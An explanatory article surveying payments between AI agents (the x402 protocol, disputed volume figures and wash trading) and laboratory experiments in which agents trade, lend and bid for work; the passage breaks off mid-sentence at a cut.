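# Emergent Economic Structures Among AI Agents and How to Monitor Them

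## What is an economy among AI agents?

An economy among AI agents is a set of markets in which programs built on AI models buy services from one another, using money that belongs to the people and organisations behind them. For example, a furniture maker asks a software assistant whether oak is likely to get more expensive next year. The assistant hires another company's research agent at one cent per question. The research agent pays a data service for recent timber prices, then pays the provider of a large AI model to process the figures and write up the result.

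The furniture maker is invented, but every type of service in the example is on sale. Developer documentation from Swarms, a toolkit for building agents, includes sample code for a research agent that charges $0.01 per request. Base's *Data fetching*, a guide for developers on the Base blockchain, explains how an agent can pay data providers for each call. The Stellar Development Foundation reports that the AI company Nous Research bills for each use of its Hermes 4 model over the same payment system, though the foundation promotes its own blockchain and so has an interest in reporting such uses. In May 2026, AWS's *Agents that transact* (2026) announced a preview of a service from Amazon's cloud business that lets agents pay for data, web content and other agents. These examples don't show how much money actually moves this way.

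### The basic terms

The assistant and the research agent are both *AI agents*, meaning software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions, including purchases, with little step-by-step human direction. The furniture maker is the assistant's *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a survey by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues of how agents may affect markets, uses "principal" for anyone who deploys an agent, including both the firm selling research and the customer buying it.

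The research agent's last purchase was *inference*, which means running a trained AI model to get an output. Inference is the main operating cost of an agent. Providers bill for it by the *model token*, a unit of text that is often a word or a piece of one. A model token is unrelated to a *crypto-token*, which is a transferable digital asset on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. A *stablecoin* is a crypto-token whose issuer aims to keep its value fixed against a currency, usually the dollar. Agents using the AWS service and those in the Base guide pay in stablecoins.

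The payments follow a protocol called x402, named after 402, the web's status code for "payment required". When an agent requests a resource, the seller's server replies with that code and its payment terms. The agent's wallet, a program that holds its funds, then makes the payment. The agent sends proof of payment to the server, which delivers the resource. In the AWS version, the developer sets a spending limit beforehand, and the infrastructure enforces it regardless of the model's output.

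The research agent quotes its price in dollars and receives USDC, a dollar stablecoin. The dollar is the *unit of account*, the unit in which a seller quotes prices, and USDC is the *means of payment*, what the buyer hands over. The distinction seems minor with a dollar stablecoin, but the unit of account and the means of payment can be quite different. *ClawCoin* (2026) is a proposal for an agents' currency. It starts from the problem of which unit an agent should quote and settle in when its largest recurring cost is computing. A seller could quote in units of computing and still take dollars. Paying in computing is harder, because providers tie inference quotas to accounts, so one agent cannot transfer its quota to another.

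Every completed payment can leave an entry in a *transaction log*, which records the parties, the amount and the time. For most observers, these logs are the first available evidence of what agents are doing with money.

### Planned or unplanned, open or sealed

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly from Google DeepMind, uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where agents transact with one another. It classifies these economies by origin and by boundary. An economy is *intentional* if somebody built it for a purpose, such as safe experimentation, and *emergent* if it arose as a by-product of many people adopting the technology. It is *permeable* to the extent that events inside it can affect the ordinary human economy and vice versa, and *impermeable* if it is sealed off.

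Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) covers two of the four combinations. The AI company set up a marketplace for 69 of its employees, gave each a budget of $100, and had copies of its model Claude negotiate every deal without human approval. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then brought in their belongings and exchanged them. That market was intentional and permeable. Anthropic ran three more markets at the same time, with the same participants and goods, but nobody exchanged anything as a result of those deals. These markets were intentional and close to impermeable, though not entirely, because participants saw and rated the results. The real market was more permeable only because Anthropic had promised to honour its trades.

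The best candidate for the emergent and permeable case is the trade that x402 makes possible on the open web. AWS's announcement mentions a directory of more than 10,000 endpoints, or addresses where a program can buy something. Companies designed the payment protocol and the directory, but no one planned what sellers would offer there or which agents would buy it, and the agents pay with real money. A market can use real money without being emergent. Khaleej Times' *AI agents start spending real money, signalling new commerce shift* (2026) reports that agents at a developers' event in Abu Dhabi in October 2026 bought coffee from merchants and paid one another for services, spending over $1,000 in a day. That market was permeable but organised, since the agents' wallets came preloaded with USDC and the host, XDC Network, covered the transaction fees.

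Economies that are both emergent and impermeable are the hardest to find examples of. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that some separation might arise by itself if people and AIs find it awkward to transact with each other. The closest example comes from a laboratory. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) describes test environments where resources were limited and agents needed energy to keep operating. Without explicit economic instructions, the agents exchanged resources, gave one another temporary support and negotiated over access to opportunities. Their trade was emergent, but the researchers had built the closed environment and its scarcity.

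Tomašev and colleagues argue that, unless something changes, the world will drift into a vast and highly permeable agent economy that nobody designed. They concede that, in the extreme case, this just means agents taking part in the existing economy. They worry about contagion, and cite as a precedent the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading set off or at least worsened a sudden collapse in share prices. But a fully impermeable economy would be useless to the humans it is for, so they want partial insulation by design. This might include a separate currency for agents with supervised exchange into ordinary money, auctions in which every user's agent starts with the same budget, verifiable credentials, and automated overseers that pass difficult cases to people.

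The paper acknowledges an obstacle, which is that permeability results from many separate choices and no single actor controls it. Anthropic could seal three of its four markets because it ran all four, but nobody runs all the markets on the open web.

*Virtual Agent Economies* presents a framework and a set of proposals. It contains no payment data or experiments, and it describes its own forecast as an assumption. The framework is useful for sorting evidence, but the paper should not count as evidence that a large agent economy exists or is coming.

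### Why economists expect markets to change

The main economic argument dates from 1937, when Ronald Coase explained the existence of firms by the cost of using markets. Besides paying the price, a buyer has to find out what the prices are, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the seller keeps to it. Buying makes sense when the price plus these transaction costs is less than the cost of doing the job in-house. Shahidi and colleagues observe that AI agents may be able to do this transaction work at very low marginal cost. If transaction costs fall, jobs that firms and households used to do for themselves, or never did at all, become worth buying.

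The furniture maker's one-cent question shows how much can depend on *t*. Suppose the answer is worth fifty cents. At a price of one cent, the purchase is worth making as long as arranging it costs less than 49 cents. If the buyer has to register an account, choose a subscription and keep track of a password, ten minutes of a person's time costs far more than that, and the sale never happens. Base advertises that none of these steps are needed.

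Bargaining changes for a similar reason. People settle partly because they are busy. An agent is limited by computing power rather than free time, so it can start early, run many negotiations at once and continue long after a person would have given up. Shahidi and colleagues imagine agents haggling in January 2026 over holiday rentals for the summer of 2027.

Markets will not necessarily work better as a result. When applying for a job takes no effort, employers receive too many applications and find it harder to pick the right candidate. Sellers facing tireless comparison shoppers have a reason to make their prices harder to compare. The same chapter cites a precedent from the internet, which many economists expected to eliminate price differences between sellers by making search easy. Those differences largely remained. Shahidi and colleagues leave the net effect on welfare as an empirical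 question, which seems right.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey of open questions for economists, suggests that agents may also cut the cost of coordination inside a firm, so that *m* falls along with *t*. It cites a model in which falling organisational costs abruptly shift an economy from many specialised firms to a few large ones spread across many industries. The assistant, the research agent and the data service might then all belong to one company, with no market between them. Whether agents trade in markets or work inside firms depends on which cost falls faster, and neither survey offers an estimate.

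### Why the theory may not fit

Economic theory assumes participants who pursue definite goals reasonably consistently. Hadfield and Koh doubt that AI agents fit this assumption unusually well, even though developers train them to optimise. An agent may well be optimising something, but training does not guarantee that it is what the designer intended. They compare this to an employment contract that cannot cover every contingency. The evidence on behaviour is also thin and mixed. Some experiments have found language models choosing as a textbook decision-maker would, but other work disputes that the models have stable preferences at all. Models have changed since the latest version of Hadfield and Koh's chapter, from December 2025, but they expected this and tried to base their argument on features that do not depend on any particular model.

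In markets, small departures from theory can grow large once many agents interact. Agents may make mistakes when they buy for their principals. In a big market these mistakes hardly matter if they are independent and average out to zero. But thousands of agents may be copies of one model and make some of the same mistakes. If each agent's error has a shared part with variance *s*² and an independent part with variance *e*², the average error across *n* agents has variance *s*² + *e*²/*n*. Adding agents shrinks only the second term. If the shared error is a slight bias towards certain marketplaces, prices there will stop reflecting what people want, however many buyers there are.

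### What counts as an emergent structure

An *emergent structure* is a lasting market pattern that arises from many agents' interactions and that no participant or rule-maker specified. Here "emergent" describes a pattern within a market, whereas Tomašev and colleagues use it to describe how a whole economy originates. Emergent structures in this sense can therefore form in a designed market, and an economy that arose without a plan can still have many rules.

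The definition is deliberately strict, to exclude patterns that come from rules or defaults. If no agent on a platform spends more than $50 in a session because developers set that limit, or every payment is in USDC because the wallets handle nothing else, the pattern comes from a rule. Defaults are easier to miss. The Swarms sample charges $0.01 per request, and so does the example in Base's *x402 payments*, a guide to setting up paid services. An observer who found thousands of services charging exactly one cent might attribute the price to competition, even if the sellers had simply copied it from an example.

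A price gap in Project Deal fails as an example of emergent structure for other reasons. Sellers whose agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, got $2.68 more on average for the same item than sellers whose agents ran on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Nobody specified that gap, but it came from a difference between two models that Anthropic had assigned, and the market lasted only a week. Hadfield and Koh cite a better example from simpler software: in studies in the laboratory and in German petrol retailing, separate pricing algorithms arrived at prices above the competitive level without needing any agreement between the sellers.

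Agent markets might become concentrated, with a few sellers holding most of the market. The usual measure of *market concentration* is the *Herfindahl-Hirschman index* (HHI), the sum of the squares of all sellers' percentage market shares, which ranges from near 0 to 10,000 for a monopoly. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, for which the HHI is 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. American merger authorities consider a market highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800, according to the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*.

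The *Gini coefficient* measures inequality, from 0 when all members of a group hold the same amount towards 1 when one member holds everything. Our World in Data's *What is the Gini coefficient?* explains it as the expected gap between two randomly drawn members, divided by twice the mean. For the same four firms, the expected gap is 5 points and the mean is 25, so the Gini coefficient is 5/50, or 0.1.

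A market can be highly concentrated even when its sellers have almost equal shares. It can also be unconcentrated but unequal. If ten sellers each have 5 percent of the trade and 990 others split the remaining half evenly, the HHI is about 250 and the Gini coefficient is 0.49. The HHI depends heavily on the number of sellers, while the Gini coefficient measures only how unevenly they share the trade, so it is 0 for a monopolist.

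## How much do AI agents pay one another today?

AI agents pay one another very little, as far as anyone can measure. Software has made well over a hundred million payments through x402, but most of the money moved between wallets that seem to be linked, and ordinary scripts probably account for much of the rest. One set of tests puts AI agents' spending through x402 at between $150,000 and $1.9 million over about sixteen months. Nobody has established how much of that went to other agents.

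### One payment, step by step

In Glassnode's *Agentic Payments*, the data company offers agents blockchain statistics through x402. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, describe the stages of such a purchase:

1. The agent requests the data.
2. The seller's server replies "402 Payment Required" with a price.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation to transfer that amount of USDC to the seller. No money moves yet.
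4. The agent repeats its request with the authorisation attached. A *facilitator*, a service that processes payments for sellers, checks the signature, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network fee.
5. The server delivers the data.

The facilitator pays the network fee, so an extra payment costs the buyer almost nothing beyond the price. The blockchain records only the transfer, and the request, reply and delivery happen elsewhere. A shop or trading venue can use the same kind of signed transfer without x402. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of a public agent registry, therefore treats a count of these transfers as an upper bound on x402 payments.

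Cards suit larger payments than most agents make. The crypto trading firm Keyrock found that 76 percent of agents' payments fall below the 30-cent fixed fee common on card networks, according to LeoDex's *AI agents settle $73M on crypto rails, Keyrock report shows*. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), written for the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs, lists alternatives that other companies have built. Google's AP2 checks that a user authorised an agent's purchase, and a protocol from OpenAI and Stripe lets people buy from shops inside a chat. The closest rival to x402 is the Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and the payments company Tempo. An agent using it can approve a spending limit once and then make many small payments under it, as Armani (2026) explains in *Dune Digest 051*, and can also pay by card. Payments through the protocol totalled about $25,000 in its first few weeks,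 in spring 2026, according to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*.

Outsiders can see the full payment volume of only one of these systems, x402. The counts below exclude card payments and payments between accounts at the same company.

### What the payment counts include

The most quoted figure comes from Chainalysis, which sells blockchain analysis. In an October 2026 report, it counted about 138.5 million x402 payments on Base by the end of September, according to Ishtiaque (2026) in *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions*. More than 87 percent were for between $0.0001 and $0.10, according to BTC-ECHO's *USDC im Aufwind?*.

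A few large payments account for most of the value. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) covers all signed USDC transfers in August, whether or not they came from x402. On Base, the median transfer was 0.6 cents, but the average was about $3.70 (9.7 million transfers totaling $35.9 million).

Buyers pay for data, search results, code reviews, financial analysis and inference. Wallets linked to the United States made 88.1 percent of the inference payments that Chainalysis could locate, and Chinese wallets made 0.1 percent. In iProUP's *Agentes de IA empiezan a mover millones con criptomonedas* (2026), Eric Jardine, head of research at Chainalysis, suggests that Chinese developers may run open models on their own machines. Hodge sorted the identifiable sellers on Base by month and found that the mix kept changing. Activity in late 2025 was mostly speculation in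 new crypto-tokens, along with a burst of payments to one AI analysis service. A single payment contract dominated the first half of 2026, and AI services returned in the middle of the year.

Almost all of this trade is in USDC. Keyrock put USDC's share at 98.6 percent, and Hodge found 99.6 percent of the value in USDC, using a test that would have detected any other currency. This dominance is a weak example of an emergent structure. It looks more like a default that sellers kept, because nearly every seller in the catalogue asks for USDC and the standard x402 payment on Base relies on a type of transfer that USDC supports.

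A popular monthly figure is less reliable than the Chainalysis count. iProUP reports about 75 million payments worth $24 million for July 2026 but gives no source. The numbers match the dashboard on x402.org, the protocol's own website. According to Solana Compass' *Solana claims top spot on x402 as AI agents settle 33M USDC*, the dashboard showed 75.41 million payments worth $24.24 million for the 30 days to 24 August. The headline's 33 million USDC covers one week on Solana alone, yet it is more than the dashboard's total for all chains over a month.

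The dashboard also doesn't match the independent counts. Ling and colleagues found only 25.3 million payments on Base from January to 23 June 2026. The month in their data closest to the dashboard's figure is November 2025, when Base alone carried 64 million. The dashboard probably stopped updating and journalists kept attaching new dates to its figures, so the $24 million should not count as a measurement of any month in 2026.

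### How the total depends on the rules

Keyrock counted $73 million in agent payments over a year. Visa's page lists about $15 million in "adjusted" volume for x402 since its launch in May 2025. Both figures date from around spring 2026, and both companies have something at stake, since Keyrock trades crypto and Visa runs a card network and contributed to the Machine Payments Protocol. Fortune's *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network* (2026) compares the higher figure with the $14.5 trillion that Visa processes in a year, which is about 200,000 times as large.

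Three investigations explain their rules in enough detail to show what causes such differences. Ling and colleagues are university researchers. TRM Labs and Bitquery both sell blockchain data or analysis, though their conclusions are unfavorable to the market they serve. The last two values in the table are calculated by applying Hodge's percentages to the screened total.

| Study and scope | What counts | Value |
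|---|---|---|
| Bitquery, five blockchains, August 2026 | All signed USDC transfers | $2.59 billion |
| | The same, without one contract on Arbitrum | $317 million |
| Ling and colleagues, Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | All signed USDC transfers | $772 million |
| | Transfers through known x402 facilitators | $44.1 million |
| | The same, without provably fictitious payments | $20.3 million |
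| | Only payments that leave a linked group of wallets or involve no such group | $12.8 million |
| | Only those that also reach a service in Coinbase's catalogue | $0.19 million |
| Hodge, three blockchains, May 2025 to September 2026 | Transfers through known x402 facilitators | $52.7 million |
| | After screening for self-payment, bulk flows and sellers with under ten buyers | $25.6 million |
| | Payers that could plausibly be agents | $1.9 million |
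| | Payers that pass a stricter test | $0.15 million |

The contract on Arbitrum is a bridge, which moves USDC from one blockchain to another. It has nothing to do with agents, but it accounts for nearly nine tenths of Bitquery's headline figure. Its median payment was $749.

Even counts of payments on Base are hard to reconcile. Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million by 23 June, and Bitquery found one wallet that made another 13.2 million between mid-July and early September. Those add up to about 150 million, but Chainalysis counted only 138.5 million up to the end of September. The three evidently use different rules for which payments count as x402.

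### The dispute over wash trades

A *wash trade* is a trade with oneself, made to look like real business. Operators have a reason to make wash trades on x402, because public indexes rank services by number of payments and the promoters of some crypto-tokens cite payment volume. Wash trades are also cheap. Ling and colleagues estimate that the facilitators paid about $356,000 in network fees for all 136.7 million payments.

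Identical amounts, activity at all hours and a shared source of funds suggest wash trading among human traders, but they are weak evidence of it among AI agents. A genuine agent may well pay the same tenth of a cent all night from a wallet that its platform tops up. Ling and colleagues instead traced who had funded each wallet and where sellers sent the money they received. They called a payment fictitious only if a wallet paid itself or the money stayed in a completely closed group of wallets.

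By that test, 21 percent of the payments were fictitious, and they accounted for 54 percent of the value. Three wallets made 27 million payments to themselves in November 2025 and then stopped within two seconds of one another. They made over two fifths of that month's payments on Base.

Another 64 percent of payments stayed within a group of linked wallets that sent at least some money outside the group. An operator called lnpay, for instance, had 337 wallets make 31.6 million payments to its own hub. The hub took in $415,765 and returned all but $6,917 to the wallet that had funded the group.

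It is less certain that these linked payments are wash trades. A platform that holds wallets for customers could be serving real demand, and Ling and colleagues make no claim about anyone's intent. They therefore put independent trade between $0.19 million and $20.3 million. The lower figure is not a firm minimum, because a buyer and seller with no detected link may still be related. However, the catalogue also omits genuine sellers who never listed themselves, which could make the figure too low.

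By contrast, Dune's *Agentic payments*, a guide to one of the data company's datasets, classifies x402 payments with "high" confidence as commerce between businesses. That classification is hard to defend if 85 percent of the payments on Base stayed within a group of linked wallets.

Chainalysis sees signs of lasting use. Among wallets that first received funds in the third quarter of 2025, 70.6 percent received more within 30 days. For the second quarter of 2026 the share was 89.3 percent, according to the Turkish news report *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı*. But the calculation covers only wallets that paid on at least two separate days, and suspect wallets are more likely to meet that condition. In the data from Ling and colleagues, only about 2 percent of suspect wallets were active on only one day, compared with 73 percent of all payers. An operator refilling its own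 wallets would also raise the rate, just as a returning customer would.

However, the number of paying wallets on Base fell from 175,234 to 14,581 between October 2025 and January 2026, while payments per wallet rose from 23 to 832. The longest fall in volume began on 1 January, the day the largest facilitator started charging a fee per payment, though some operators were winding down that month anyway. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025), a survey since updated with newer data, followed a single x402 contract on Base and found that the contract's activity in August 2026 was 0.5 percent of its March peak.

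### Agents or scripts?

Even an honest purchase may involve no AI, because a scheduled script can go through the same five steps as an agent and leave the same record. Hodge therefore applies a permissive test and a strict one. To pass the permissive test, a payer's payments must average less than a dollar and vary in amount. To pass the strict test, the payer must also have kept this up for months and either appear in a public agent registry or have bought from more than one seller. Of the screened $25.6 million, 7.5 percent passes the permissive test and 0.6 percent passes the strict one. Hodge also estimates agents' spending in 2026 at roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month, which is consistent with the strict result.

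Both tests assume that agents vary the services they use and the prices they pay, while scripts repeat the same payment. Hodge concedes that many real agents may repeatedly pay one service the same price, which would make the estimate too low. The estimate could also be too high, since a script can easily vary the amounts it pays. The wallet that made 13.2 million payments on Base sent them all to one address, at 183,820 different prices and a rate of about three payments a second for 52 days. Hodge's screen for bulk flows should catch a case this extreme, but not a smaller one.

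That wallet and a one-cent loop on Polygon, another blockchain, made 83 percent of the transactions Bitquery classed as agent payments. The rest, about 2.2 million a month, are spread over thousands of buyers and sellers. Bitquery reports in its summary that agents on the two blockchains moved about $57,000 in August, but its detailed figures show that sum for the Polygon loop alone. At its usual price of 0.7 cents per payment, the Base wallet would add about $90,000 over the 52 days.

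Ling and colleagues found that customers of advertised services, the more credible buyers, mostly paid during one part of the day, whereas wallets in the linked groups paid at a nearly constant rate around the clock. Much of the real demand therefore seems to depend on when people are awake, whether it reaches the seller through an agent or a script.

### Shops, data companies or other agents

An agent's purchase is agent-to-agent trade only if the seller is an agent too. When agents shop for consumers, the seller is usually an ordinary retailer. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) reports a forecast by the research firm eMarketer that agents will complete $1.44 billion of American online retail sales in 2026. That is far more than x402 has carried, but it is only a forecast.

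Consumers have been slow to let AI agents make purchases for them. In March 2026, OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout, its feature for buying things inside ChatGPT, and tried again with a ChatGPT wallet before that year's holiday season. Digiday also cites a survey by Okta, which sells identity software, in which 31 percent of consumers said they were likely to let an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it first, while 41 percent said they would not do so at all.

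The typical seller on x402 offers data or software and earns almost nothing. In June 2026, Coinbase's catalogue had 25,163 listings for Base, but these used only 811 payment addresses, and only 249 of those addresses had ever earned $10. Bitquery found that the median seller on Base took in $2.50 in August, when fewer than 6 percent of July's sellers received anything. But roughly three quarters of the 1,300 or so sellers with ten or more payments in July were still trading in August.

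None of these studies could establish how many of the sellers were agents, but the pattern of payments gives some indication. The furniture maker's research agent earns money from one agent and spends it with two suppliers. If such chains were common, many wallets would both earn and spend. But Ling and colleagues found that money flowed from buyers to a few hubs, with almost no payments back and hardly any routes through intermediaries. Most pairs of the 40 largest hubs shared no customers.

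This is not conclusive, because an agent could earn through one wallet and spend from another, but it fits software paying companies, or operators paying themselves, much better than agents trading with one another. The clearest cases of agents on both sides of a deal are still small and organised, such as Anthropic's Project Deal, which had $4,000 of sales among employees.

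## When do agents start to trade without being told to?

In experiments, AI agents have started to exchange resources unprompted when they needed a scarce resource to keep running and had a tool for transferring it. When researchers removed the need but left the tool, the transfers almost stopped. Payment records can't show whether agents trade unprompted, because they don't include the developer's instructions. Researchers who build a closed world know the instructions and can change one condition at a time, but so far these worlds have been small and used invented currencies.

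### A world with an energy bill

*AI Agent Economics*, by Lingyun Zhang and Shang Shang, tests this most directly. Its 12 main worlds each ran for 25 days with six identical agents. The agents can send messages, hold elections and transfer *energy*, a balance they need to keep operating. Each agent starts with 38 units and uses 3 a day, plus 0.08 every time it calls its AI model, so even talking uses energy. New energy comes only from three cybersecurity puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and a program checks each solution before releasing the energy. Only one agent can work on each puzzle.

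An agent's balance changes like this:

energy tomorrow = energy today − model calls − daily charge + puzzle rewards + energy received − energy sent

An agent that reaches zero stops for good.

The agents made 18,349 model calls over 791 agent-days, or about 23 per agent per day. An agent starts with 38 units. On a typical first day, it spends 1.84 units on calls (23 at 0.08 each) and 3 on the daily charge, which leaves 33.16. If it solves the easiest puzzle, it earns 14 units and has 47.16. If it then gives 2 units to another agent, it has 45.16. With no income, its initial 38 units would last just under eight days at this rate of spending.

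The agents could have earned enough for everyone, since three solved puzzles bring in 70 units a day and six agents use about 29. But they solved only 62 puzzles across all 12 worlds, and the total reward of 944 units implies that at least 54 of those were the easiest kind. The average agent ran for 11 of the 25 days.

The prompt told agents to survive. It did not tell them to trade, lend, share or keep their promises.

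### What the agents did

The agents made 86 transfers worth 135 units, about a seventh of what the puzzles paid. Two of the 12 worlds had no transfers. In 34 cases, the recipient had too little to pay the next daily charge, and 32 of those transfers gave it enough. Zhang and Shang also counted 18 loans and three deals in which an agent voted for a candidate in exchange for a puzzle and received the puzzle.

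Most of this is trade only in a loose sense. The agents mainly gave and lent, and none of the categories Zhang and Shang counted is a sale at a price. The votes for puzzles come closest to a purchase, but they leave no payment record.

The elections were meant to test whether the winner's power over the puzzles matters or only the title. In six worlds, the elected agent decided who got the puzzles. In the other six, the agents held the same elections, but software assigned the puzzles at random. Inequality was measured as the average, over all days, of the Gini coefficients for puzzle assignments so far and for current energy. It was 0.085 higher where the winner had real control, mostly because of energy, where the gap was 0.149, compared with 0.020 for assignments. Agents that have stopped count as having zero energy, so the measure mixes unequal earnings with unequal survival. Real control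 also had benefits, since puzzles went unassigned on fewer days and the longest spell any agent spent without one was shorter.

Zhang and Shang then changed one thing at a time. They ran four new worlds for each change and compared each set with the same four matched worlds.

| Change | Transfers in the matched worlds | Transfers after the change |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to survive | 41 | 46 |
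| Neutral symbols in place of political words | 41 | 47 |
| Energy has no effect on survival | 41 | 1 |

The consequences of running out of energy greatly affected the agents' behavior, while the wording made little difference. When running out no longer mattered, agents hardly ever transferred energy, although they could still see their balances and make transfers. They kept competing for puzzles, though. Promises of access rose from 9 to 36, and completed votes-for-puzzles deals from 2 to 5. The reason isn't clear, since the rewards were no longer useful. Developers train these models to complete tasks, so the agents may seek out tasks regardless of the reward.

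### How far the inference holds

Zhang and Shang also ran a world with no puzzles, in which an elected leader chose packs of public resources for the group. The agents sent 83 messages and made no transfers. Zhang and Shang conclude that in this world, balances, elections and a transfer tool were not enough to get agents trading without productive work.

A single world is weak evidence for this. Two of the 12 worlds with puzzles also had no transfers, so even if puzzles made no difference, a single world would have no transfers about one time in six. The agents also stopped for a different reason. All six used up a separate quota of model calls while they still had energy. Zhang and Shang correctly point out that the agents therefore had energy to give. But none of them was about to run out, so they may have made no transfers because nobody needed energy, rather than because there was no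 work to do.

The comparison with harmless energy is better designed, but its results depend heavily on the model. Half the worlds used GPT models and half used DeepSeek. Of the 40 transfers that disappeared, 39 came from two GPT worlds. The matching DeepSeek worlds had only one or two transfers to begin with. The rise in promises came entirely from DeepSeek. The claim that "transfers stop while competition continues" therefore combines the behaviour of two different models. The same two GPT worlds also accounted for nearly half of the 86 transfers in the main experiment.

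The inequality result is more robust because the gap has the same direction in both model families. Its *p*-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if control made no difference, was 0.025, exactly the threshold Zhang and Shang had registered in advance.

Small populations are a general weakness of this research. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) notes that economic simulations often use only two agents and a fixed way of interacting.

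### What else exchange seems to need

Money and a way to pay do not guarantee much trade. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 agents in a simulated Nepali town with jobs, 762 businesses and tools for paying one another and setting prices. Raising tourist arrivals twelvefold from the lowest setting raised business revenue 4.6-fold, but wages barely moved and agents changed only about 0.3 percent of menu prices. In a typical run, agents used the price-setting tool 18 times in about 28,000 actions. Regmi and colleagues also gave 20 randomly chosen agents 5,000 rupees each, and nearly two weeks later they still had 96.7 percent of it.

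A short experiment can make such an economy look more static than it is. Over two simulated weeks, the ranking of agents by wealth hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.964 between start and finish). The correlation was lower over longer periods, at 0.832 over 12 weeks and 0.752 in a single 26-week run.

SpaceMolt, an online game whose players are all AI agents, gives a rough idea of what starts trade. At first, two players could trade directly only if they docked at the same space station at the same time, and almost none did. According to the developers' own account, SpaceMolt's *We Built an Economy in Six Days* (2026), they then added an exchange, where an order waits until somebody takes it, and trade picked up a little. In Coase's terms, the exchange had cut the cost of finding a partner, but there was still little that anyone needed. The developers then gave the stations factories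 that consumed supplies, along with automated managers and budgets to buy those supplies. Six days after the exchange opened, they counted 169,634 trades.

The post is promotional, and it does not separate trades between agents from trades with the station managers, which follow simple rules and use no AI. PC Gamer's *This space MMO was coded by AI, is played by AI* (2026) found that the agents mostly mined. The order of events still fits what happened in the energy worlds. Demand mattered at least as much as the means of exchange, and here the developers had to build the demand.

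Agents must also be able to rely on one another. According to *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026), self-interested agents without constraints tend to cheat in repeated dilemmas, and the gains from trade collapse. No rule in the energy worlds required repayment, but Zhang and Shang counted a loan only if energy flowed back within a day. Their total of 18 loans therefore leaves out any that a borrower kept, so it doesn't contradict Ng and Shen's claim.

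The choice of model may matter as much as any of these conditions. When Regmi and colleagues replaced the model that ran their townspeople, every outcome they measured changed, whereas deleting the agents' memories had no detectable effect. A need for resources won't lead to trade if the agents don't act on it. Fortune (2026) describes a simulated society of GPT-5-mini agents that ended after seven days because the agents neglected their own survival.

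### What "emergent" can mean here

All these economies are intentional in the sense that Tomašev and colleagues use, so the question is whether any pattern inside them is emergent.

Zhang and Shang supplied the transfer tool, the ballot and the puzzles in the energy worlds, so the ability to trade was not emergent, but they did not specify how agents would use it. A transfer alone is weak evidence of emergent trade, since an agent may use a tool simply because it is on the list. Loans are stronger evidence because there was no lending tool, so agents had to combine a message about a debt with a transfer each way. Agents made these loans without instructions, and only where balances had consequences. They did not invent the idea, since language models learn from text that is full of loans.

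An emergent structure also has to last, but the loans were over within a day, and most agents had stopped well before day 25. Nobody has shown that a lending custom outlived the agents who began it.

### When the market is built in

A designer can also make agents pay for the right to act. Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) did this in *Economy of Minds* to get groups of limited agents to solve problems together. Each agent has its own instructions, a condition for when to step in, a bid and a balance. At each step, the agents whose conditions are met enter an auction. The highest bidder acts, pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and collects any reward.

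Suppose a planner wins the opening auction with a bid of 2, which it pays to the system. An executor then wins the next auction with a bid of 3, which it pays to the planner, and solves the problem for a reward of 10. The planner makes a profit of 1 and the executor makes 7. An agent can therefore profit without receiving the final reward, as long as it leaves the problem in a state that another agent will pay to take over.

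Every agent pays rent between problems. The system deletes agents whose balance has fallen below zero and adds new ones. Some of the new agents are variations on rich agents, and others are corrected versions of failed ones. The system sets each new agent's bid just above the highest rival bid, so that the agent gets at least one turn, and the bid then stays fixed.

| Task | Economy of Minds | Comparison |
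|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, accuracy | 57.0% in the best run, 43.9% on average | 51.9%, one agent without restrictions |
| Financial research, accuracy | 65.0% in the best run, 52.5% on average | 45.0%, one agent with every tool |
| Scientific research, accuracy | 20.0% in the best run, 8.5% on average | 5.0% and 1.8%, a rival method |
| Chip design, energy × delay (lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1, one agent without restrictions |
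| Data transfer, cost (lower is better) | 657 in the best run, 673 on average | 930, a rival method |

In mathematics, the group improved a great deal from its starting score of 15.9 percent, but it beat the single agent only in its best run and did worse on average.

The auction also doesn't explain most of the gains. In financial research, removing it lowered average accuracy from 52.5 to 48.0 percent, while removing the corrected versions of failed agents lowered it to 26.0 percent. Selection among agents contributed more to accuracy than bidding did, and the system switches payments off during the final tests.

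In *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, an article from the institute behind the project, John (2026) says that the groups had 10 to 17 agents, whose roles came largely from their prompts. John also says that agents bid according to how well suited they are to a step, but in the paper an agent decides only whether to enter the auction, and its price never changes. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) describes another market with a built-in auction, though its agents learn how to bid.

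The payments between agents in *Economy of Minds* are not an emergent structure, no matter how many the log contains. The mix of surviving agents is a better candidate, because Qi and colleagues wrote the selection rule and the starting roles but did not decide which lineages would grow. When they added a generalist with access to every financial tool, its lineage grew for a while and then shrank back to one agent, while two lineages of specialists grew to between five and eight.

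### What happens once agents are in a market

Even compulsory trade can produce patterns that nobody specified. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) published predictions and pass marks before running the tests they covered. All the agents used Claude Opus 4.8.

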